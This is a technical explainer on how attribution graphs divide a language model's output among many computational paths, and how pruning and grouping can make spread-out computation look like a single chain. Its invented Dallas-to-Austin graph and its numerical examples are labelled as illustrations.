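# One-Path Explanations of Language Model Behaviour That Is Spread over Many Paths

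## What is an attribution graph, and what do its paths represent?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of the model's internal activity, and each edge has a number showing how much one piece contributed to another. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the current form in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Other groups soon rebuilt the tools. Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing these graphs on several openly available models. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues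 counted more than 7,000 graphs users had generated on the public website Neuronpedia.

A short prompt can yield an attribution graph with millions of edges, and even after researchers prune it for readability, it often keeps hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then tend to report a chain. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the chain runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", although Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut operating alongside it. Ameisen and colleagues describe their typical hypothesis as "Feature A activates Feature B, which increases the likelihood of Token X", and call such statements snippets of the graph. Each snippet follows one path, which contributes one term to a sum of very many. How much of the model's behaviour a snippet accounts for depends on what the nodes, edges and paths represent.

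### Features in place of neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs new tokens one at a time. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, and both add their results to the stream. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many heads, each of which computes weights that set how much one position draws from each earlier one. The MLP works within a single position, where a bank of neurons transforms the stream's contents. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more probable.

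Neurons are hard to use in explanations because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. To get around this, they train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active on any given token. These units are called features. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and many features match a concept that has a name, such as a state, a sport or the first letter of a word.

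Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced circuits with transcoders that each covered one layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. The transcoder approximates each MLP's output by summing, over all features at that layer and earlier ones, each feature's activation times the vector it writes there. Training penalises both the mismatch with the real MLP and the amount of feature activity. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer research model in *Circuit Tracing* has 10 million features, of which 88 are active per token on average. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active.

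The number of steps in a path depends partly on the type of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the per-layer version, consisting entirely of Copenhagen features that pass the same signal upward. The cross-layer version collapses all of them into features at layer 1. In the example graphs they publish for a capital-city analogy, the average path length is 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it can also hide real structure. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

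### The replacement model and its local version

Swapping every MLP for the transcoder's imitation of it gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matches the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases from this test by keeping only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, small mismatches compound from layer to layer, and a replacement that differs from the original on half of the test prompts is a weak basis for explaining any particular output.

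They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it, and add that gap back in as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its residual stream, at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

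The local model matches the original exactly because it is built to. The match would be exact even with a poor transcoder, since a larger correction would make up the difference, so it is not evidence that the features work the way the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the two models respond alike when disturbed.

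### Nodes, edges and sums

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node:

- A feature node is one active feature at one token position.
- A token node is the embedding of one token in the prompt, the vector with which the model's processing of that token begins.
- An error node is the correction for one MLP output at one position.
- An output node is the logit of a candidate next token.

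Edges run from feature, token and error nodes to feature and output nodes. In practice, the software keeps only some of these nodes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and the ten most probable output tokens, or fewer tokens if those covered 95% of the next-token probability.

For an edge from a source feature s to a target t, the weight is

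A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight from the source to the target in the local model. For token and error nodes the formula is the same, except that there is no separate activation to multiply by. Everything between two features is linear once the attention patterns and denominators are fixed, and so the total input to a target, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

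h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + A(s₃→t) + …

Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature has a threshold of 3 and four incoming edges: +3 from one feature, +1.5 from a second, −1 from a third and +0.5 from an error node. The total is 4, so the feature is active. Removing the first source lowers the total to 1, and removing the second lowers it to 2.5, so the feature becomes inactive in either case. Someone who reports only the largest edge would correctly write that the first source activates the feature, but would leave out the second source, which was just as necessary here, along with the inhibition from the third and the unexplained contribution from the error node.

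A path is a sequence of such edges from a token or error node to an output. It represents the part of the output's score that arrives through those particular nodes. Because each node is a sum of many inputs, the number of paths grows quickly. Ten features at each of three successive stages, all connected, give 1,000 routes that visit one feature per stage. Dunefsky and colleagues built their graphs by extending paths one step at a time, keeping the strongest at each length, and merging the paths they kept, so that a node's attribution is the sum over all the distinct paths that begin there. Assigning each path a fraction of the output requires a further convention, the path share.

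An edge also combines many paths, because its weight w(s→t) adds up every linear route between two features, whether straight along the residual stream or through one or more attention heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) notes that the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version that received extra training to make its attention sparse. Over ten pruned graphs, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attribution. A single edge in a graph of the ordinary model may therefore combine routes through many heads.

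### What frozen attention leaves out

Researchers freeze attention patterns because attention weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, through products and a normalising step called softmax. If the patterns could vary, one feature's effect on another would depend on everything else in the prompt, and a single number on the edge between them could not describe it. With the patterns held at their observed values, a head carries information from one position to another by a linear rule. The graph can then include what a head moved, but not why it drew from that position rather than another.

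For some prompts, the attribution graph omits the interesting part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it explains the output only by the presence of "Sally" in the text. It doesn't reflect the fact that the earlier "Sally" came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that picked out 1945 as correct.

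Kamath and colleagues later filled in much of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a sum of interactions between features at one position and features at the other, so they could rank those interactions by size. In the "Sally" case, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what a small set of heads could match against, the model began to offer generic aunt names. However, to keep track of individual heads, they replaced transcoders with another kind of feature, and attributions through the MLPs were no longer linear.

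The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, though some outputs depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answered a question would have to mention that the features for declining were inactive, but a graph of active features has no nodes for them.

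### Where error nodes come from

Error nodes are the corrections from the local replacement model. Each one has outgoing edges, because the missing activity affects later features, but no incoming edges, because nobody has broken that activity down into features whose inputs could be computed. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A path traced backward to an error node ends there, with no label for what the node represents.

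Ameisen and colleagues report a sizeable normalised reconstruction error, about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. These figures are averages over layers, and the effect on an output can be larger because errors feed into later steps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoder designs over 100 prompts and reports a best replacement score of 0.617. This means that roughly 62% of the influence that could be traced to the output started at the prompt's tokens, and the other 38% at error nodes.

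Attribution graphs work less well on prompts that look unlike ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list as a main limitation that in many cases there are too many error nodes to follow the important circuits.

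### The acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation. The 18-layer model completed it with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a separate token for capital letters, so "dag" is a single token. Any contributions from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" must therefore combine in one prediction.

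To make the diagram readable, the researchers group features that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes and treat each supernode as one unit. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. They share a supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers group the features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms but found none that covered every grouping they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a method to reduce the manual work.

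The diagram has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, with labels such as "say D_" and "say _A". These lead to "say DAG" features and to the output. The "Digital" and "Analytics" paths also meet before the output, at a group labelled "say DA_". Every group also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry there with no other feature in between. Two more groups, one for being inside an acronym and one for an N at the start of an acronym, also promote the answer.

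Each arrow in this simplified picture is a sum of edges. The "say D_" box holds six features, so the arrow to it from the three "Digital" features covers up to eighteen edges, each with its own set of routes through the attention heads. A one-path account such as "Digital" to "say D_" to "say DAG" would explain where the D comes from, but not the A or the G.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though the model must somehow take into account that the N is already written in order to continue with D. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly on the attention patterns. Their method holds those patterns fixed, so a contribution of that kind would not appear on any path.

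## How is an effect divided among the paths of a graph?

Edge weights in an attribution graph are not comparable from one node to the next. A weight of 3 is most of a feature's input if the other weights are small, but very little of it if they are in the hundreds. To calculate what fraction of an output a path carries, Ameisen and colleagues first divide the absolute value of each weight by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1.

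### Path share and influence

Write A for the resulting table of fractions, with a row for each target t and a column for each source s:

A(t, s) = |weight of the edge s→t| ÷ sum of |weights of all edges into t|

The path share is the product of the fractions along a path. If a token x feeds a feature f, which feeds a feature g, which feeds the output y, then

path share = A(f, x) × A(g, f) × A(y, g)

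A path's share is the probability that a random walk backward from the output follows exactly that path. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs at random, with probabilities equal to their fractions, and it stops at a token or an error node because neither has inputs. Since the walk always follows some path, the shares of all the paths into one output add up to 1.

Influence sums the shares of every path between two nodes. A two-step path from s to t passes through some node w in between, so the total strength of the two-step paths is A(t, w) × A(w, s) summed over every possible w. That sum is what one gets by multiplying the table A by itself. *SCAN*, a paper on editing what a model knows, *SCAN* (2026), derives the three-step case in the same way, as A³. The full influence table is

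B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The closed form holds because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The series also ends by itself here, since edges only run forward through the model and no path can be longer than the longest chain of nodes. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows of B, weighted by each token's probability.

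In terms of the walk, a node's influence on the output is the probability that the walk passes through it. One walk can pass through several nodes, so their influences overlap and do not add up to 1.

### An invented graph with 17 paths

The following graph uses invented numbers and is loosely modelled on the Dallas prompt, whose real graph is far larger. The output is "Austin". Two features, Say-1 and Say-2, promote that word, and three others represent Texas. "Dallas" and "capital" are tokens. One error node is in an early layer and another is in a late one.

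| Node | Fractions of its input |
|---|---|
| "Austin" | Say-1 0.30, Say-2 0.20, Texas-1 0.10, Dallas 0.13, capital 0.05, late error 0.22 |
| Say-1 | Texas-1 0.40, Texas-2 0.20, capital 0.20, early error 0.20 |
| Say-2 | Texas-1 0.30, Texas-3 0.30, capital 0.20, early error 0.20 |
| Texas-1 | Dallas 0.70, early error 0.30 |
| Texas-2 | Dallas 0.60, early error 0.40 |
| Texas-3 | Dallas 0.50, early error 0.50 |

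Multiplying along every route gives the next table. Each filled cell above the totals is one path, and there are 17 of them.

| Nodes passed on the way to "Austin" | From Dallas | From capital | From an error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (direct edge) | 0.130 | 0.050 | 0.220 |
| Texas-1 | 0.070 | | 0.030 |
| Say-1 | | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Say-2 | | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Texas-1, Say-1 | 0.084 | | 0.036 |
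| Texas-2, Say-1 | 0.036 | | 0.024 |
| Texas-1, Say-2 | 0.042 | | 0.018 |
| Texas-3, Say-2 | 0.030 | | 0.030 |
| Total | 0.392 | 0.150 | 0.458 |

Suppose a reader starts at "Austin" and follows the strongest edge back at each step, first to Say-1, then to Texas-1, and then to Dallas. This gives a simple explanation in which Dallas activates Texas, Texas activates a feature for saying "Austin", and the model outputs "Austin". This path's share of the effect is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.084.

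Two other paths are stronger. The direct edge from Dallas carries 0.13, and the late error node carries 0.22. The reader missed both because the edge from Say-1 is larger, at 0.30, but six different paths end with that edge and split the 0.30 among them. Choosing the strongest edge at every step therefore doesn't guarantee the strongest path. Practical search algorithms are less prone to this error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for example, builds its graphs with the algorithm of Dunefsky and colleagues, which keeps many partial paths at once.

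The chain accounts for more of the influence if the reader treats the three Texas features as one group and the two Say features as another. Four paths then count as the same chain, and their total is 0.084 + 0.036 + 0.042 + 0.030 = 0.192. If the reader claims only that Dallas worked through Texas, without the Say step, the direct edge from Texas-1 also counts and the total is 0.262. The reader could therefore report 8%, 19% or 26% depending on how specific the claim is, and in each case most of the influence comes through other paths.

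The share would be slightly different if read off a grouped diagram. Ameisen and colleagues compute an edge between two groups by averaging over the features in the receiving group. In this graph, the edges are 0.60 from Dallas to Texas, 0.60 from Texas to Say, and 0.50 from Say to "Austin", and their product is 0.18. The average weights Texas-1 and Texas-3 equally, although Texas-1 has more than four times as much influence on the output as Texas-3.

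### Two scores for the unexplained part

The error nodes supply 0.458 of the influence in this graph. The replacement score is the remaining 0.542, the fraction that starts at tokens. This is a little below 0.617, the best result in the *Cross-Layer TopK* comparison.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For every node that has inputs, it takes the fraction of them that comes from nodes other than error nodes, and then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence:

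completeness = Σ influence(t) × (1 − error fraction of t) ÷ Σ influence(t)

The output has an influence of 1, which is its weight. The other weights are 0.30 for Say-1, 0.20 for Say-2, 0.28 for Texas-1 and 0.06 each for Texas-2 and Texas-3. The score is the weighted sum, 1.442, divided by the total weight, 1.90, which is about 0.76.

The gap between completeness (0.76) and the replacement score (0.54) comes from paths that start at an error node and then pass through understood features. For example, one path runs from the early error node through Texas-1 and Say-1 to the output. Two of its three edges connect nodes that the reader can label, so the path counts as mostly explained under completeness. It adds nothing to the replacement score because it doesn't start at a token.

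Neither score is a property of the prompt or the model alone. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computed both for 300 conversations of two, four and six turns, and both rose with length. One possible explanation, which the paper suggests but does not test, is that longer conversations spread the computation over more feature nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that when a reader assembles a diagram on Neuronpedia, its scores count only the features the reader put into groups. A score of 0.7 therefore means something different for a full graph than for a reader's diagram.

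### When inputs cancel

All of the shares so far come from unsigned weights. Suppose that a feature has four inputs of +6, +5, −4 and −3, for a net input of 4. Without signs, the inputs total 18 and the share of the +6 is a third. Ameisen and colleagues also allow a version that sets negative weights to zero, which makes the share 6 out of 11, or 55%. Measured against the net input, the share is 150%. Each figure is correct under its own convention, but a reader who sees only "a third" would not guess that the other three inputs sum to −2 and that the feature would be inactive without the +6.

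The unsigned version also gives the −4 input a share of 22%, the same as if it had pushed the feature up. In *Every Component is a Lookup* (2026), Chen, van Stein and Plaat object that an earlier unsigned method gives suppression the same sign as promotion. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) had a related problem when it ranked a model's individual weights by the absolute size of their attribution, which can select connections whose effects oppose each other. The ranking did find weights that mattered, since removing the top ten raised the model's loss by more than the average control did in 16 of 18 conditions. But the size of an attribution doesn't show which way it pushes. Signs also combine along a path, so a feature that inhibits an inhibitor helps the output.

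Keeping the signs, though, lets shares grow without limit as the positive and negative inputs come closer to balancing. If the −3 in the example were −6, the net input would be 1 and the share of the +6 would rise to 600%. UNPACK, the method that Chen and colleagues propose in *Every Component is a Lookup*, limits the shares by setting a minimum for the denominator, but the credit it passes back through the model then no longer adds up exactly.

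Shares also don't account for thresholds. In the earlier example of a feature with a threshold of 3, the +1.5 input has an unsigned share of 25% and the +3 input has 50%, yet the feature depended on both equally. A share describes how much a source contributed to the input on this prompt, which can be quite different from the effect of removing that source.

Some evidence suggests that the unsigned measure is still a useful guide. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, compared the change in later features with the influence the graph assigned, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablation better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than a feature's activation. These comparisons support the sum over all paths between two nodes, but they don't test the share of any single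 path. A graph could get the sums right and still divide them wrongly among the paths.

### Why long chains get small shares

Each step multiplies a path's share by the fraction of the node's input that comes from the previous node, which is below 1 whenever the node has any other input. If each node on a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it, a path of three edges has a share of 0.51 and a path of seven edges 0.21. In the invented graph, every link in the strongest-edge chain is at least 0.30, but the chain's share is 0.084.

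Ameisen and colleagues measure this by summing the powers of A only up to a chosen length. In the invented graph, paths of one, two and three edges carry nearly equal amounts of token influence (0.18, 0.17 and 0.192). The three-edge paths, which include the explanation a reader would give, together carry about a third of the token influence.

Path length also helps explain a pair of results in *Circuit Tracing*. For one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Per-layer graphs have longer paths, averaging 3.7 edges against 2.3 in the capital-city example. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives roughly 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.40 for the per-layer graph,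 close to the replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the drop occurs because longer paths have more steps where error can enter.

How finely one divides the nodes matters just as much. Suppose that a larger transcoder split Texas-1 into two features, each carrying half of its effect. The model would be unchanged, Dallas would still have an influence of 0.392, and the replacement score would still be 0.542. But the graph would have 23 paths, and the strongest-edge chain's share would halve to 0.042. Suppose instead that the signal from Texas-1 to Say-1 passed through an extra feature that received 20% of its input from an error node. The chain's share would fall to 0.067 and the replacement score to 0.525.

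Features do split in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a better transcoder can make every individual path look weaker. A path share of 8% means little unless one knows how many near-duplicates its nodes have. Influence through the whole group of near-duplicates is a steadier quantity to report.

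Multiplying fractions is one of several conventions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which scores tokens in models that handle images and text, also sums over all paths but adds a parameter that lets the researcher set how much to discount long ones. *RIFT* (2026) instead scores a token by a single path. It treats the attention links between tokens like resistors and uses the token's path of least resistance to the output. In tests that changed the input, adding resistances along a path predicted a token's influence better than multiplying attention weights did on most of the datasets. *RIFT* also argues that summing over all paths is misleading, because early tokens get credit just for having more routes to the final position.

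That result is a fair objection to the assumption that counting more paths always gives a truer picture. It applies to attention between tokens, which differs from attribution graphs of features. However, Chen and colleagues report something similar for UNPACK, where early attention heads and MLP layers accumulate large scores because many paths cross them.

### Methods that score whole paths

Path shares come from the local replacement model. Several groups have instead tried to score complete paths in the original model.

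Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, start from a weakness of earlier methods. Researchers usually test an edge by replacing the signal that passes along it, but this disturbs every path that shares the edge. In the invented graph, cutting the edge from Say-1 to "Austin" would remove six paths at once. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, removes one path and leaves the others in place. For a path from component a through b and c to the output, where f is what each component computes and x is its normal input, the changes are

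Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Component b receives its usual input minus the signal from a, and only the resulting change in b's output goes on to c. The change in c's output then goes into the final layer's input, and the path's score is how far the model's output moves. Unlike path shares, the scores of separate paths need not add up to the total effect, because the components are nonlinear.

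The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the model, so the search begins at the output, extends paths backward one component at a time, and drops any partial path whose score falls below a threshold. Brunello and colleagues justify this by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence. They also assume that a complete path contributes no more than its final part does. This assumption can fail when inputs cancel. For example, a component with inputs of +6, +5, −4 and −7 has no net effect, so the search would drop it along with the four large paths that run through it.

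Brunello and colleagues tested Isolating Path Effects on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Other researchers had already identified by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, and the method recovered 97.5% of its nodes and 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit and the full model, where 0 is a perfect match, the better version of the method scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small. For the larger Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in the larger model. The benchmark accepts only scores for edges, so they had to sum the scores of all paths through each edge. The good result for GPT-2 small is therefore evidence more about edges than about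 paths.

UNPACK divides the score of the output token among the components that wrote to the final position, without removing anything. It then divides each component's part among the earlier components that drove it, and repeats this until the whole score has been assigned to the input tokens. Unlike an attribution graph, it also follows the signals that determine where attention heads attend. The result is a list of named paths, each with a sign and a size. On the same kind of sentence, Chen and colleagues traced the signal into one attention head in GPT-2 small for a single prompt. The strongest path through the head's value input, which carries the content the head copies, ran from the second mention of the repeated name through the first MLP and had a size of +14.5%. The next two paths went through other attention heads. The 14.5% figure is for the input to one head, and the path's part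 of the final answer would be smaller.

How an effect is divided depends heavily on the rules for assigning credit. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the rules on 100 prompts, and the share of prompts on which the correct name got the most credit ranged from 1% to 97%. The three weakest versions followed only one of an attention head's three inputs. But the three complete versions also disagreed, at 51%, 64% and 97%, mostly because two of them gave a lot of credit to the marker at the start of the text. The researchers also write that paths through many components carry "increasingly diluted credit", and that their stored list of 2,000 paths may omit important ones.

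Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, use "effect" in another sense, to mean how often a path survives pruning. They split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts that add up to the layer's output, then prune the network for small batches of text. To isolate a skill, such as repeating an earlier sequence, they count only the cases where the path survives for the original text but for neither of two altered versions without the skill. Because the score is a frequency, a path that always appears but barely changes the output would rank above one that appears half the time and changes it a lot.

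Even after this filtering, a single skill involved between 325 paths (for passing on information from the previous token) and 622 (for one form of learning from examples in the prompt). Removing a skill's paths almost always changed the model's next token, while removing 50 or 500 random paths had far less effect. This supports the selection as a whole but doesn't show how the effect is divided among its paths.

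It would be useful to know what fraction of an output the strongest path accounts for, or the strongest ten together. In the invented graph, the four strongest paths account for half of the influence, and it takes eleven of the 17 to reach 80%. The main results of these three methods are rankings, counts and benchmark scores, and the same fraction can't be calculated from them for a real model. There are hints both of concentration in a few paths and of spread over many. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides up a model's weights instead of its activity, a graph of six components in two pathways nearly matches the top two pathways of a graph of 150, although the smaller graph is not a full account. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searches for minimal sequences of layers that are enough to recall a fact, and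 allows that one fact can have several, of different lengths.

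## What do pruning and grouping remove before the graph is read?

Before interpreting an attribution graph, researchers use software to delete most of its nodes and nearly all of its edges, and then they merge many of the remaining features into groups. Nobody could follow the computation without these steps, but they also remove much of the evidence that it ran along several paths. The result can look more like a single chain than the original graph did.

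### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues publish their pruning procedure as pseudocode. It relies on influence, the summed strength of all paths from a node to the output:

1. Turn the edge weights into unsigned fractions, as for path shares.
2. Compute each node's influence on the output.
3. Sort the nodes from most to least influential and keep a running total of their influence.
4. Keep nodes as long as the running total is within 80% of the sum over all nodes. Delete the others, along with their edges.
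5. In the smaller graph, rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1 again and recompute the influences.
6. Give each remaining edge a score, which is the fraction of the target's input that it supplies times the target's influence.
7. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

This typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. A smaller fraction of edges remains because an edge survives only if both of its ends do. If edges were spread evenly, deleting 90% of the nodes would delete about 99% of the edges, and step 7 would only have to cut the rest by a factor of five.

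Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret, and they call the values arbitrary. They also warn that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the share of influence that survives. One reason is that influences overlap, so long paths have more weight in the sum in step 4 than direct edges do.

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute only part of the graph. They start from the output, trace back only from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a target number of nodes. They count a node as an error until they trace back from it.

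They illustrate the effect of the threshold with the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes the first 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Removing the next 82 reduces it by 0.13, and removing the 28 after that reduces it by 0.12. The average loss per node is about ten times as large for those last 28 nodes as for the first 99. At the default threshold, therefore, pruning is already reducing completeness sharply, at least for this prompt.

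Ameisen and colleagues find that they can generally cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing only 20% of completeness. Completeness is the more lenient of their two scores, though. Deleting a node breaks every path through it, so the same cut probably lowers the replacement score more.

### The invented graph after pruning

The invented graph for "Austin" is small enough to prune by hand. It has nine nodes below its output, and their influences add up to 1.90. Suppose the software ranks all nine, as in the pseudocode, but keeps the prompt's tokens whatever their rank.

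| Node | Influence | Running total ÷ 1.90 | Kept at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.392 | 0.21 | yes |
| Say-1 | 0.300 | 0.36 | yes |
| Texas-1 | 0.280 | 0.51 | yes |
| early error | 0.238 | 0.64 | yes |
| late error | 0.220 | 0.75 | yes |
| Say-2 | 0.200 | 0.86 | no |
| capital | 0.150 | 0.94 | yes, as a token |
| Texas-2 | 0.060 | 0.97 | no |
| Texas-3 | 0.060 | 1.00 | no |

Pruning removes Say-2, Texas-2 and Texas-3. The edge rule then removes nothing, because even the weakest remaining edge has nearly 4% of the total edge score. Nine of the 17 paths remain, but the only features left are Texas-1 and Say-1, and one feeds the other. A reader will therefore see a single chain of features from Dallas to "Austin", with a few side inputs.

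The surviving token paths carry 0.394 of the original influence, down from 0.542. The loss is easy to miss if the software deletes the three nodes and rescales what remains, as in step 5. Say-1 then appears to supply 0.375 of the input to "Austin" instead of 0.30, and Texas-1 0.50 of the input to Say-1 instead of 0.40. The chain's share rises from 0.084 in the full graph to 0.375 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.131.

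| | Full graph | Pruned, with deleted nodes counted as error | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chain | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Replacement score | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Completeness score | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as error when they score a pruned graph, which corresponds to the middle column. Multiplying the rescaled fractions along a path instead gives the right-hand column. By those figures, the pruned graph explains the output about as well as the full one, and the chain is more than 50% stronger.

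The deleted features did the same jobs as the ones that stayed, and the pruned graph still correctly shows that Dallas worked through Texas. But it gives the wrong idea of how much the computation depends on any one feature. The full graph has another Texas feature supplying Say-1 and another Say feature promoting "Austin", and the pruned graph shows neither.

The pruned graph also depends on the threshold and on how finely the transcoder divides its features. At a threshold of 0.9, Say-2 survives, and the graph shows two routes from Texas-1 to the answer, through features that promote that answer. If a larger transcoder split Texas-1 into two equal features, as in the earlier example, each would have an influence of 0.14, just below "capital". The 80% rule would then keep both Say features and delete all four Texas features. The reader would see no Texas step, although the Texas features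 together would have an influence of 0.40, more than any other node in the graph.

This happens because the rule ranks features one at a time, so a step spread over many features can lose all of them. Grouping the Texas features before pruning would have kept the step in the graph, but researchers usually prune first and group what remains.

### The same thresholds in later work

Later researchers have often kept the 80% and 98% defaults, though the effect varies with the graph. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Each of their graphs explains one feature at one image position and one generation step. With the same two thresholds, pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of only about 2.4 and the number of edges by about 10.

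The reduction was smaller partly because the graphs had already lost so many nodes. Mazur and colleagues trace back from at most 1,000 features per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor, and fold the features they didn't reach into a special kind of error node. They then merge all copies of a feature at different positions, which shrinks a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to under 1,000. They point out that merging keeps the total exact but can hide cancellations. For example, a feature that contributes +5 from one part of the image and −4 from another becomes a single node contributing +1. Pruning comes afterwards, so such a feature could rank low and be removed. Unlike the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues, *DifFRACT* never prunes the transcoder's error nodes, so the graph always shows how much the features failed to capture.

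Other work on language models has used different pruning thresholds. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, generated graphs on Neuronpedia with a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.85, then removed more nodes before analysing them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used node thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4 with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At 0.7, their graphs had about 585 features, while the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues had 27 nodes at the same threshold. The two sets of graphs come from different models, transcoders and prompts, and with a gap this large, the threshold is a poor guide to how much detail a reader will see.

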